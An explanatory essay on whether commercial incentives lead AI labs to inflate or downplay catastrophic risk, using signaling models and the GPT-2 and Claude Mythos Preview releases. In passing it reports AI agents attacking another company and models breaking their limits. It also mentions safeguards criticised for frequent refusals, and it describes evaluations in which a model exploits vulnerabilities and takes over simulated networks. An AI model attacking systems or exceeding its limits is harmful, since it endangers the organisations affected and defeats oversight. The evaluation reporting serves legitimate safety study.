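# Do commercial incentives make AI labs overstate or understate catastrophic risk?

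## Two opposite claims about why labs warn of catastrophe

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have long spoken publicly about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2023 the chief executives of those three labs signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they continued to build AI. In January 2026, when Anthropic was already a leading seller of AI to businesses, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI.

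Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists the usual reasons people who believe this keep building AI: the benefits may outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building some, and a lab that stops leaves the field to rivals it trusts less. Those reasons explain how a sincere person could keep building, but not why their employer would let anyone talk about extinction in public. People disagree about how commercial incentives affect such talk. Some critics think it is good for business. Others, including researchers who have quit the labs, think commercial pressure makes the labs say less about the risk than they otherwise would.

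### What the numbers refer to

People in the field call someone's estimate of the probability of an AI disaster their "p(doom)". Most of these figures are informal. Amodei gave his on stage when an interviewer asked. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The other figures in the table come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which reported a survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers.

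| Who | When | Estimate | Of what | Over what period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Before September 2025 | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, formerly at Google | Before September 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given | Axios |
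| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | International Business Times |
| 1,489 respondents to AI Impacts | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18% | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | SMARTmania |

These figures can't be used to rank people by how worried they are, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Amodei's 25% is for a future that goes very badly, which could happen without killing everyone, so it is compatible with a much lower figure for extinction. His two numbers also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future and suggests a rough split more than a forecast. Hinton's figure excludes anything that happens after ten years. Even careful readers lose track of these differences. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put extinction at over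 10% within a decade, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

### The inflation claim

The inflation claim is that commercial incentives make labs describe catastrophic risk as greater than they otherwise would. Its defenders propose several mechanisms, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most familiar mechanism is that warnings make the product seem powerful. The audience infers that a product that might end civilisation must be very capable, so the seller doesn't have to boast. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that such a system can presumably handle your work email. Warnings may also increase trust. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026) cites studies, some from the 1940s, in which speakers who admitted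 the weaknesses of their case were more persuasive, especially to sceptics.

Critics call this sort of warning "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word, and Richard Seymour quotes his definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026): "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The word first described outside critics who accept the seller's claims of power and object only to the consequences. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) still uses it that way when it cautions people campaigning against systems such as emotion recognition, which Sharma says can never do what their makers promise. By 2026 the word was being applied to the sellers themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as the use of "hyperbolic self-criticism" to promote a technology's power, which is now its usual meaning in arguments about the labs.

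Warnings of catastrophe could also help labs raise money, because investors need a reason to spend on this scale. Seymour argues that a technology able to destroy everyone seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. Investors seem relaxed about the prospect. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the potential for apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* reported that buyers pushed Anthropic's shares 17% above the offer price on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026. This is good evidence that the warnings did not scare buyers off. It does not show whether the warnings raised the price, because the same buyers could see the company's products and growth, and nobody can observe Anthropic going public without the warnings.

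Warnings can also help labs recruit, though the audience is much smaller. A lab that calls the technology deadly and presents itself as the careful builder gives a worried engineer a moral reason to join. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told interviewers he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

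*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that talk of future catastrophe let companies present themselves as the only people able to harness their own creations. If lawmakers agree, the companies get to help write the rules, which rivals may not be able to afford to follow. Economists call this pattern regulatory capture.

Kayser-Bril also accuses the companies of distraction, saying they changed the subject while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. According to an essay in Undark, firms have an economic reason to do this, because pointing at a hypothetical threat costs far less than fixing the harm their products already do.

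Distraction is the one channel that researchers have examined in some detail, and they found little support for it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debate, companies steering discussion towards the future, and legislators focusing on the future too. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear drove the growth. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They also point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.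 Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the authors are not disinterested either.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied the public directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to the University of Zurich's summary, people who encountered apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to present threats. Neither paper settles companies' motives, because a company might have hoped to distract the public and failed.

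Kayser-Bril offers a comparison that I think cuts the other way from how he uses it.

Tobacco companies responded to bad findings by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always minimised the chance of a disaster, while AI executives publicise the chance that their products will cause one. He sees this difference as a sign of a new strategy. But if firms with dangerous products nearly always play down the danger, as Swoboda and colleagues also observe, we should expect the profit motive to lead AI companies to do the same. The executives' warnings would then need a special explanation, and one possibility is that they sincerely believe what they say.

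### The deflation claim

According to the deflation claim, commercial incentives make labs state less risk than they otherwise would. The pressures come from several directions:

- Customers want to hear that the product is under control. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.
- Lawmakers who take a warning seriously may restrict the company that gave it. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, partly for fear of what policymakers would conclude about companies like Facebook, according to a book that Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites.
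- A written estimate can reappear in court as proof that the company knew.
- Staff own shares. A ban or a long pause could wipe out much of their value, including the value of vested equity, the part that employees have already earned.
- An admission of serious danger is a reason to delay a release, and delay hands customers to a competitor.
- People like to think well of their own work. This pressure acts on belief as much as on speech, so a person under it need not be hiding anything.

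Obsolete argued in late 2024 that the founders began with strong views about both the promise and the danger of AI, then acquired investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew, of whom the regulators probably mattered most. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. He was in a position to hear them, but nobody else can check his account of those conversations.

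Both claims cite pressure from investors and lawmakers. Whether that pressure leads labs to overstate or understate risk probably depends on the content of the warning. A vague warning about some future model makes the current one look impressive, but disclosing a specific danger in the current model gives customers a reason not to buy it.

### Inflated compared with what?

"More than they otherwise would" doesn't specify a baseline, which could be what the speaker privately believes or what the evidence supports. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is 20% and says 10% in public, but the evidence supports only 1%. She is understating the risk by half relative to her own belief, while overstating it tenfold relative to the evidence.

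Much of the dispute comes from confusing these claims. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he thinks their beliefs are wrong and that the error benefits the industry. Coxon complains that executives say less than they believe, which could be true even if Seymour is right.

Money can also affect the beliefs themselves. People who think AI will decide humanity's future are more likely to join a lab, which raises the average worry inside. Those who find the work indefensible stay away or resign, which lowers it. So proof that people at labs say what they believe would not rule out that money had influenced those beliefs.

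A worse problem with the evidence baseline is that nobody knows the true risk. Meteorologists can check their forecasts against thousands of days of weather, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Shendruk objects that no data support the p(doom) figures, and Hinton, while defending 10%, conceded that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The AI Impacts survey's median of 10% is not a measurement either. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and experts who agree may all be guessing. Nobody can therefore measure a lab's bias by comparing its stated risk with the true risk.

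### Four indirect tests

What remains is to look for the traces that a bias would leave. Each of the following comparisons can mislead on its own.

If selling AI inflated estimates of risk, lab leaders should give higher figures than outsiders for the same outcome. Musk's figure is about the same as Hinton's, though Hinton left Google largely so that he could criticise it freely. Obsolete adds that if extinction talk helped technology companies in general, the heads of the largest ones would join in, but in 2024 Musk was the only one who explicitly called AI an existential risk. However, those companies sell different things from the labs, and people who choose to leave a lab may have been unusually worried to begin with. When interviewers asked Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind about marketing, she said suspicion was reasonable because a lab pays her.

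In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His September 2024 essay did not mention extinction, and the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. He seems to have played down the risk as the commercial stakes grew, though he may simply have changed his mind. Amodei fits this pattern less well. Obsolete noted a more optimistic tone in his October 2024 essay, but he gave his 25% estimate a year later and published his long warning in January 2026, when he had a much bigger business to protect.

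One kind of evidence compares what the same speaker says to different audiences. Coxon's claim about private fear is an example. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* offers another, contrasting Hubinger's figure with Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, which rated several risks as low. Such a comparison works only if both statements are about the same risk. Hubinger also called the risk from current models low, and his fear was of a later superintelligence.

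We can judge whether people believe their own warnings partly by what they give up. Coxon gave up his job. In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond to the charge that Musk raised the alarm to increase sales. They point out that he had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made that charge. The donation is decent evidence of what he believed then, but weaker evidence about his later warnings as the owner of a lab. Kayser-Bril observes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023, including Musk, kept to one.

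### How both claims can be true

A risk estimate has parts, and a company can shade them in opposite directions. In the simplest version,

risk = (chance that labs build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe) × (chance that safeguards then fail).

Suppose the evidence supports 40% for the first factor and 30% for the second, which multiply to 12%. A company that wants to impress investors and reassure regulators might talk as if the figures were 80% and 15%, which also multiply to 12%. Anyone who checked only the combined figure would find no bias, even though the company had doubled the factor that makes its product look strong and halved the one that makes its management look weak.

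Whether labs do this is disputed, starting with the first factor. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Coxon says OpenAI and Anthropic downplay the potential power of what they are building, the reverse of what Seymour and Serazio suspect. The Chinese portal 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarised a discussion in which editors at the technology site TechCrunch disagreed over a similar question. Kirsten Korosec thought that a company which keeps disclosing how its models break their limits may be showing off the models' ability, perhaps without meaning to. Sean O'Kane replied that the incidents of that summer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, looked to him like the work of firms that had not fully mastered their own models rather than polished publicity.

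## When a warning tells outsiders something: cheap talk and costly signals

The two TechCrunch editors drew opposite conclusions from the same disclosures. Most outsiders face the same difficulty, because they hear a warning from a company that wants something from them and can't see what its leaders believe. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* describes the central puzzle of persuasion as why anyone would listen to someone they know is trying to change their mind. Two of the five answers he summarises matter most here. The speaker and the listener may partly want the same thing, or the message may be easier to send when the facts support it.

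### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by being insincere. A p(doom) given on stage comes close, because nobody can check it and inventing a figure takes no more effort than giving an honest one.

Cheap talk can still inform. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver interprets it in light of what the sender wants, then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender, in effect, divides the possible truths into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in.

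Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 1. Lawmakers consider every value equally likely and want rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the lab wants them weaker by 0.1. If lawmakers believed the lab's figure, a lab that knew the danger was 0.8 would say 0.7. Once lawmakers learned to add the 0.1 back, the lab would say 0.6, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

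The lab can still send a coarser message that lawmakers can believe. Suppose it can say only "low" or "high", and lawmakers respond to each with the strictness that suits the average danger in that range. The dividing line then falls at a danger of 0.7, where the lab wants strictness of 0.6 and is equally happy with the 0.35 that "low" brings and the 0.85 that "high" brings. It prefers to say "low" when the danger is below that line and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie about which side it is on.

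This lab says "high" only when the danger is above 0.7, so lawmakers learn a lot from its warning. If the lab instead wanted rules 0.1 stricter than lawmakers do, perhaps because they would keep out rivals, the line would move to 0.3 and "high" would cover everything from 0.3 to 1. Lawmakers would then learn much less from the same word. How much they can learn from a warning therefore depends on whether the lab wants stricter or looser rules than they do, which is what the inflation and deflation claims disagree about. If the gap reaches 0.25 in either direction, the line reaches the end of the scale and lawmakers should ignore the lab altogether.

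Crawford and Sobel proved, under some assumptions, that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. A lab's leaders and the public both want to stay alive, which leaves some room for honest talk. That room is limited because they may differ over how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of the lab's success.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends the cheap-talk model to senders who have a second channel on which misreporting is costly. Labs have such channels too. A company that misleads investors in a regulatory filing may face lawsuits, which seem less likely over a p(doom) given in an interview.

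### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In its example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group a half, counting time and effort as well as money.

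Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises an applicant's wage by 1. That much education costs a less productive applicant y*, so they won't get it if y* is above 1. It costs a more productive applicant y*/2, so they will get it if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though the education is useless.

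The sorting comes from the difference in cost between the two groups. If both groups faced the same cost for the same reward, even a large cost would not sort them. Spence also noted that if education pays too well relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal.

A costly signal is an act that a lab would not find worth doing unless it believed what the act conveys. A delayed release is the obvious candidate.

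### A delayed release in numbers

Suppose a lab has finished a model and is deciding whether to announce that the model is too dangerous to release yet. To use invented figures, the announcement brings publicity worth $50m, and the delay loses $200m of sales. A worried lab also values the harm it avoids by waiting at $300m, while an unworried lab thinks there is no harm to avoid.

| Effect of delaying, in $m | Worried lab | Unworried lab |
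|---|---|---|
| Publicity | +50 | +50 |
| Lost sales | −200 | −200 |
| Harm avoided | +300 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+150** | **−150** |
| Income from restricted access | +250 | +250 |
| **Total with restricted access** | **+400** | **+100** |

Without restricted access, the worried lab gains $150m by delaying and the unworried lab loses $150m. Only the worried lab delays, so outsiders who see a delay can tell that the lab is worried, even though delaying also brings publicity. Good press from withholding a model does not by itself show that a lab was insincere, because the press might have been worth much less than the lost sales.

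A delay can stop being an informative signal if the lab sells restricted access. Suppose the lab keeps the model from the public but sells it to a few selected customers for $250m, a possibility to consider with Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The unworried lab now gains $100m by delaying, so both labs delay and outsiders can't tell from the delay which one is worried.

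Like Spence's bar, a delay separates the two labs only within a certain range. It must cost more than an unworried lab would gain from it and less than a worried lab would gain. Without restricted access, that range is $50m to $350m. With restricted access, it is $300m to $600m, so a $200m delay is too small to separate them.

Delay can also be too expensive to work as a signal. If a rival were about to launch a similar model, delay might cost $400m, and even the worried lab would release its model if it couldn't restrict access. Its failure to delay would then be weak evidence of what it believes. People who take a lab's participation in a race as proof that its warnings are empty overlook this.

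In this example, "worried" also combines believing that the harm is likely with caring about it. A lab that expected a disaster but cared little about other people's lives would behave like the unworried lab, and a lab that feared only lawsuits might behave like the worried one.

### The same point with Bayes' rule

Real labs don't divide this neatly. Some worried ones would release anyway, and some unworried ones would delay. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a lab is worried once an outsider has seen what it did:

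P(worried | act) = P(act | worried) × P(worried) ÷ P(act)

Suppose 100 labs are worried about catastrophic risk and 100 are not, so a lab picked at random has a 50% chance of being worried. Suppose also that 90% of worried labs would issue a public warning, and so would 60% of unworried labs, because warnings take little effort and attract attention. Then 150 labs would warn, and 90 of them would be worried. Hearing a lab's warning therefore raises the probability that it is worried from 50% to 60%.

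Now suppose 50% of worried labs would delay a release and only 10% of unworried labs would. Sixty labs delay, 50 of them worried, so a delay raises the probability that a lab is worried to 83%. A delay is better evidence of worry than a warning, even though worried labs are less likely to delay than to warn, because they are five times as likely as unworried labs to delay and only one and a half times as likely to warn.

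With these numbers, silence is more informative than a warning. Only ten of the fifty silent labs are worried, so silence lowers the probability that a lab is worried from 50% to 20%. If restricted access makes delay profitable, so that 45% of unworried labs now delay, the probability that a lab that delays is worried is only 53%.

Much of the argument about marketing depends on the 60% figure. People who disagree about it can reason correctly from the same warning and reach very different conclusions. A critic who thinks unworried labs would warn just as often as worried ones should learn nothing from a warning. Someone who thinks commercial pressure would keep 90% of unworried labs quiet should raise their estimate from 50% to 90%.

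Ten speeches by one executive are weaker evidence than ten independent warnings would be, because an insincere lab that has warned once will probably do so again. A warning that accompanies a delayed release also adds less than independent evidence would, since a lab that withholds a model will usually say why.

### Four kinds of cost

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions*, a report on how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or monetary loss if they back down or fail to keep their word. It uses a scheme from international relations that distinguishes four kinds of cost. Quek (2020) derived the four in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the sender incurs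 the cost and whether later conduct can change its size. The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Kind | When the sender pays | What the cost depends on | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only after breaking the commitment | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | Nothing; the money is gone either way | Large investments in testing facilities |
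| Instalment costs | Later | Nothing; payments fall due either way | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET's definition fits tying hands best, since money sunk into a laboratory is lost whether or not the spender keeps their word. The definition is also looser than the test in the worked example because it includes any penalty for breaking a promise. A penalty reveals sincerity only if it is large enough to deter an insincere company from making the promise.

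A company that can rewrite its own promise has tied its hands only to the extent that critics, customers or regulators can penalise it for the change. In 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A lab can also keep a rule but decide it doesn't apply. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wants labs to honour their danger thresholds even when they think a particular case "should not count", because he expects people rushing towards a release to rationalise. He agrees that labs may loosen rules on good evidence, but thinks they must be willing to accept some real disadvantages from following rules they have come to think are foolish.

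Instalment costs have a related weakness. As Quek points out, the sender may be able to stop incurring them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to dial back some of the safeguards from the initial release of its Mythos and Fable models, after customers raised concerns about how often the models refused requests. While the safeguards lasted, Anthropic was losing customer goodwill over them. Loosening them might mean that Anthropic gave in to commercial pressure, or that the safeguards had blocked harmless requests all along.

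Quek also ran experiments on whether costs make people believe a signal. All four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when high, but only reducible costs did so when low. He measured whether the audience believed the sender, not whether it was right to.

### GPT-4's system card and the delay of Claude

CSET applied these ideas to two decisions by labs. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. CSET found that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks received the card well, but that it was less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The main reason was OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. Competitors hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews.

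OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", not a statement, and built it on a less advanced model that its customers were already using. But outsiders judge a company by everything it does, and the launch drew far more notice than the card. Even without ChatGPT, the card would have been weak evidence of fear, because a lab that wasn't worried about catastrophe might publish one to reassure its business customers.

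CSET's other example was Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and concluded that the delay made the company's safety commitments more credible. In CSET's account, Anthropic wanted to promote norms of responsible development across the industry, and did not intend to recoup the loss by winning a larger market share later.

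That account assumes a motive that the delay is supposed to help establish. Giving up early revenue is decent evidence that Anthropic cared about something else too. But a young company might also hold back a product to build a reputation for caution, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay alone which motive it had.

Later events complicate the example further. A critic in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as frontier systems.

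Even if the critic is right, the delay could have been sincere at the time. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. They argue that a signal that would be credible if the sender's aims were fixed can fail because the people in charge change, or change their minds, and that a cost that looks large today may look trivial once the sender stands to gain much more by breaking its word. A lab that takes on new investors and grows quickly has much the same difficulty, so Claude's delay is evidence about Anthropic when it was small.

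Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, sat on OpenAI's board when it came out. According to Fortune (2024), she said the board's conflict with Altman came to a head after its publication. She also described years of distrust before that, so she was not a neutral judge of the two companies. On the other hand, publicly comparing her own company unfavourably with a rival was unlikely to make her position as a director easier.

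### What a cost leaves open

A costly signal shows that the sender is sincere, but a sincere sender can still be wrong. Suppose that 50% of the models that labs worry about are dangerous, as are 10% of the models they don't worry about. Before seeing a delay, an outsider who thinks a lab is 50% likely to be worried should put the chance that its model is dangerous at 30%. If a delay raises the chance that the lab is worried to 83%, the chance of danger rises only to 43%. Even if the outsider were certain that the lab was worried, the chance of danger would be only 50%. To justify a higher estimate, the outsider needs evidence about the model itself or about how often the lab's fears have proved right.

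Outsiders also find the costs hard to see. A lab may delay a model because it isn't finished or because the company is short of computing power. If the true cost were $30m, an unworried lab in the earlier example would make $20m by presenting an ordinary delay as a sacrifice. The lab knows the real figure, but its account of how much it gave up may be cheap talk. The same problem applies to the training pauses of 2026. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, so lawmakers may misjudge even a cost they can see.

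The third difficulty is that a cost may be an investment in reputation. A lab that loses $200m today might earn it back through the trust of regulators or cautious business customers. In the worked example, a reputation worth more than $150m to an unworried lab would make delay profitable, just as restricted access did. A signal that works can also weaken over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it. If labs learn that withholding a model earns trust, more unworried labs will do it.

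Concern for reputation can also keep a speaker honest. Spence observed that people who expect to return to a market may report accurately now so that others will believe them later. This works only if somebody eventually finds out whether the reports were accurate. Outsiders can test a claim that a model breaks into computer systems, so a lab that exaggerates may get caught, but they can't test a claim that there is a 25% chance of disaster at some unstated date. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers, governments and competitors would all gain from credible ways to show that an AI system or its developer is not a significant danger to others. With such methods, outsiders would have less need to guess how much a lab has sacrificed.

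## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release it because of the harm it might do. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI feared fake text and Anthropic feared attacks on software, rather than extinction. Both models already existed, so outsiders could eventually compare the warnings with what the models did, which they can't do with a p(doom). Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's announcement with four others and later helped to found Anthropic.

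### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

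OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

| Date | Largest public version | OpenAI's position at the time |
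|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | The full model might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May 2019 | 355 million | This version was riskier than the first, but much less so than the full model |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Several other groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse |

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Other developers had copied the staged approach for their own models. The final release came on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement (Synced, 2019).

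Some researchers called the GPT-2 announcement a publicity stunt, and they had reasons to. Along with the warning, OpenAI reported record scores on language tests, showed samples hand-picked by its staff, and invited readers to apply for jobs. Journalists could write that the model was too dangerous to release, though most researchers had no way to check that claim.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a milder view. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, a similar model, so he objected more to the publicity than to the caution.

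Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision in the same article as practice. He argued that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, they will need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and somebody has to create the first ones. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the decision weaker evidence that the model was dangerous, since a lab that wants practice might withhold a fairly harmless model.

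Other commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for release, though its author was not ready to say which side was right.

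The commercial motive was weaker for GPT-2 than for later models. In February 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell. Publicity may well have been valuable to it, since it set up a for-profit arm a month later and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in July, but it gave GPT-2 away.

OpenAI's partners tested some of the fears during the staged release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped to select the samples. In a later survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

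When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The public had only had the smaller versions until then, so this did not prove that the original caution was unnecessary. Still, the finding made OpenAI's warning look excessive, and a company that wanted to keep people frightened for publicity would probably not have published it.

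Once much more fluent chatbots became widely available in the 2020s, fraudsters and propagandists used them for phishing, fake articles and social media posts, all of which OpenAI had listed as possible misuses in 2019. OpenAI had also predicted that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. But the misuse of later systems doesn't show that releasing GPT-2 in February 2019 would have done any damage.

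### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

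Anthropic described in detail only flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For many of the others, it published cryptographic hashes. These short codes, each computed from a document, let anyone confirm later that the document hasn't changed. Anthropic could therefore keep the flaws secret until somebody fixed them and still commit to specific findings that outsiders could check afterwards.

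Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic wanted to offer models of this class to all its users once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

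Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the dangerous abilities had come from general improvements to the model, not from special training in cybersecurity. If so, other labs would probably reach them soon by improving their own models, and Anthropic's restraint could delay their spread only briefly.

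On the Core Memory podcast, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had a reason to belittle its new model, and he had given dire warnings himself, but he could still be right. His phrase suggests both that Anthropic was exaggerating and that it was using fear to sell, and these claims need separate evidence.

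### What independent tests found

The best early check on the first point came from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models but doesn't sell them. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

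The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

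With only ten attempts, two equally capable models could easily differ by three successes through luck. The second simulation is better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was more capable. The networks were also easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model began each attack already inside the network. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

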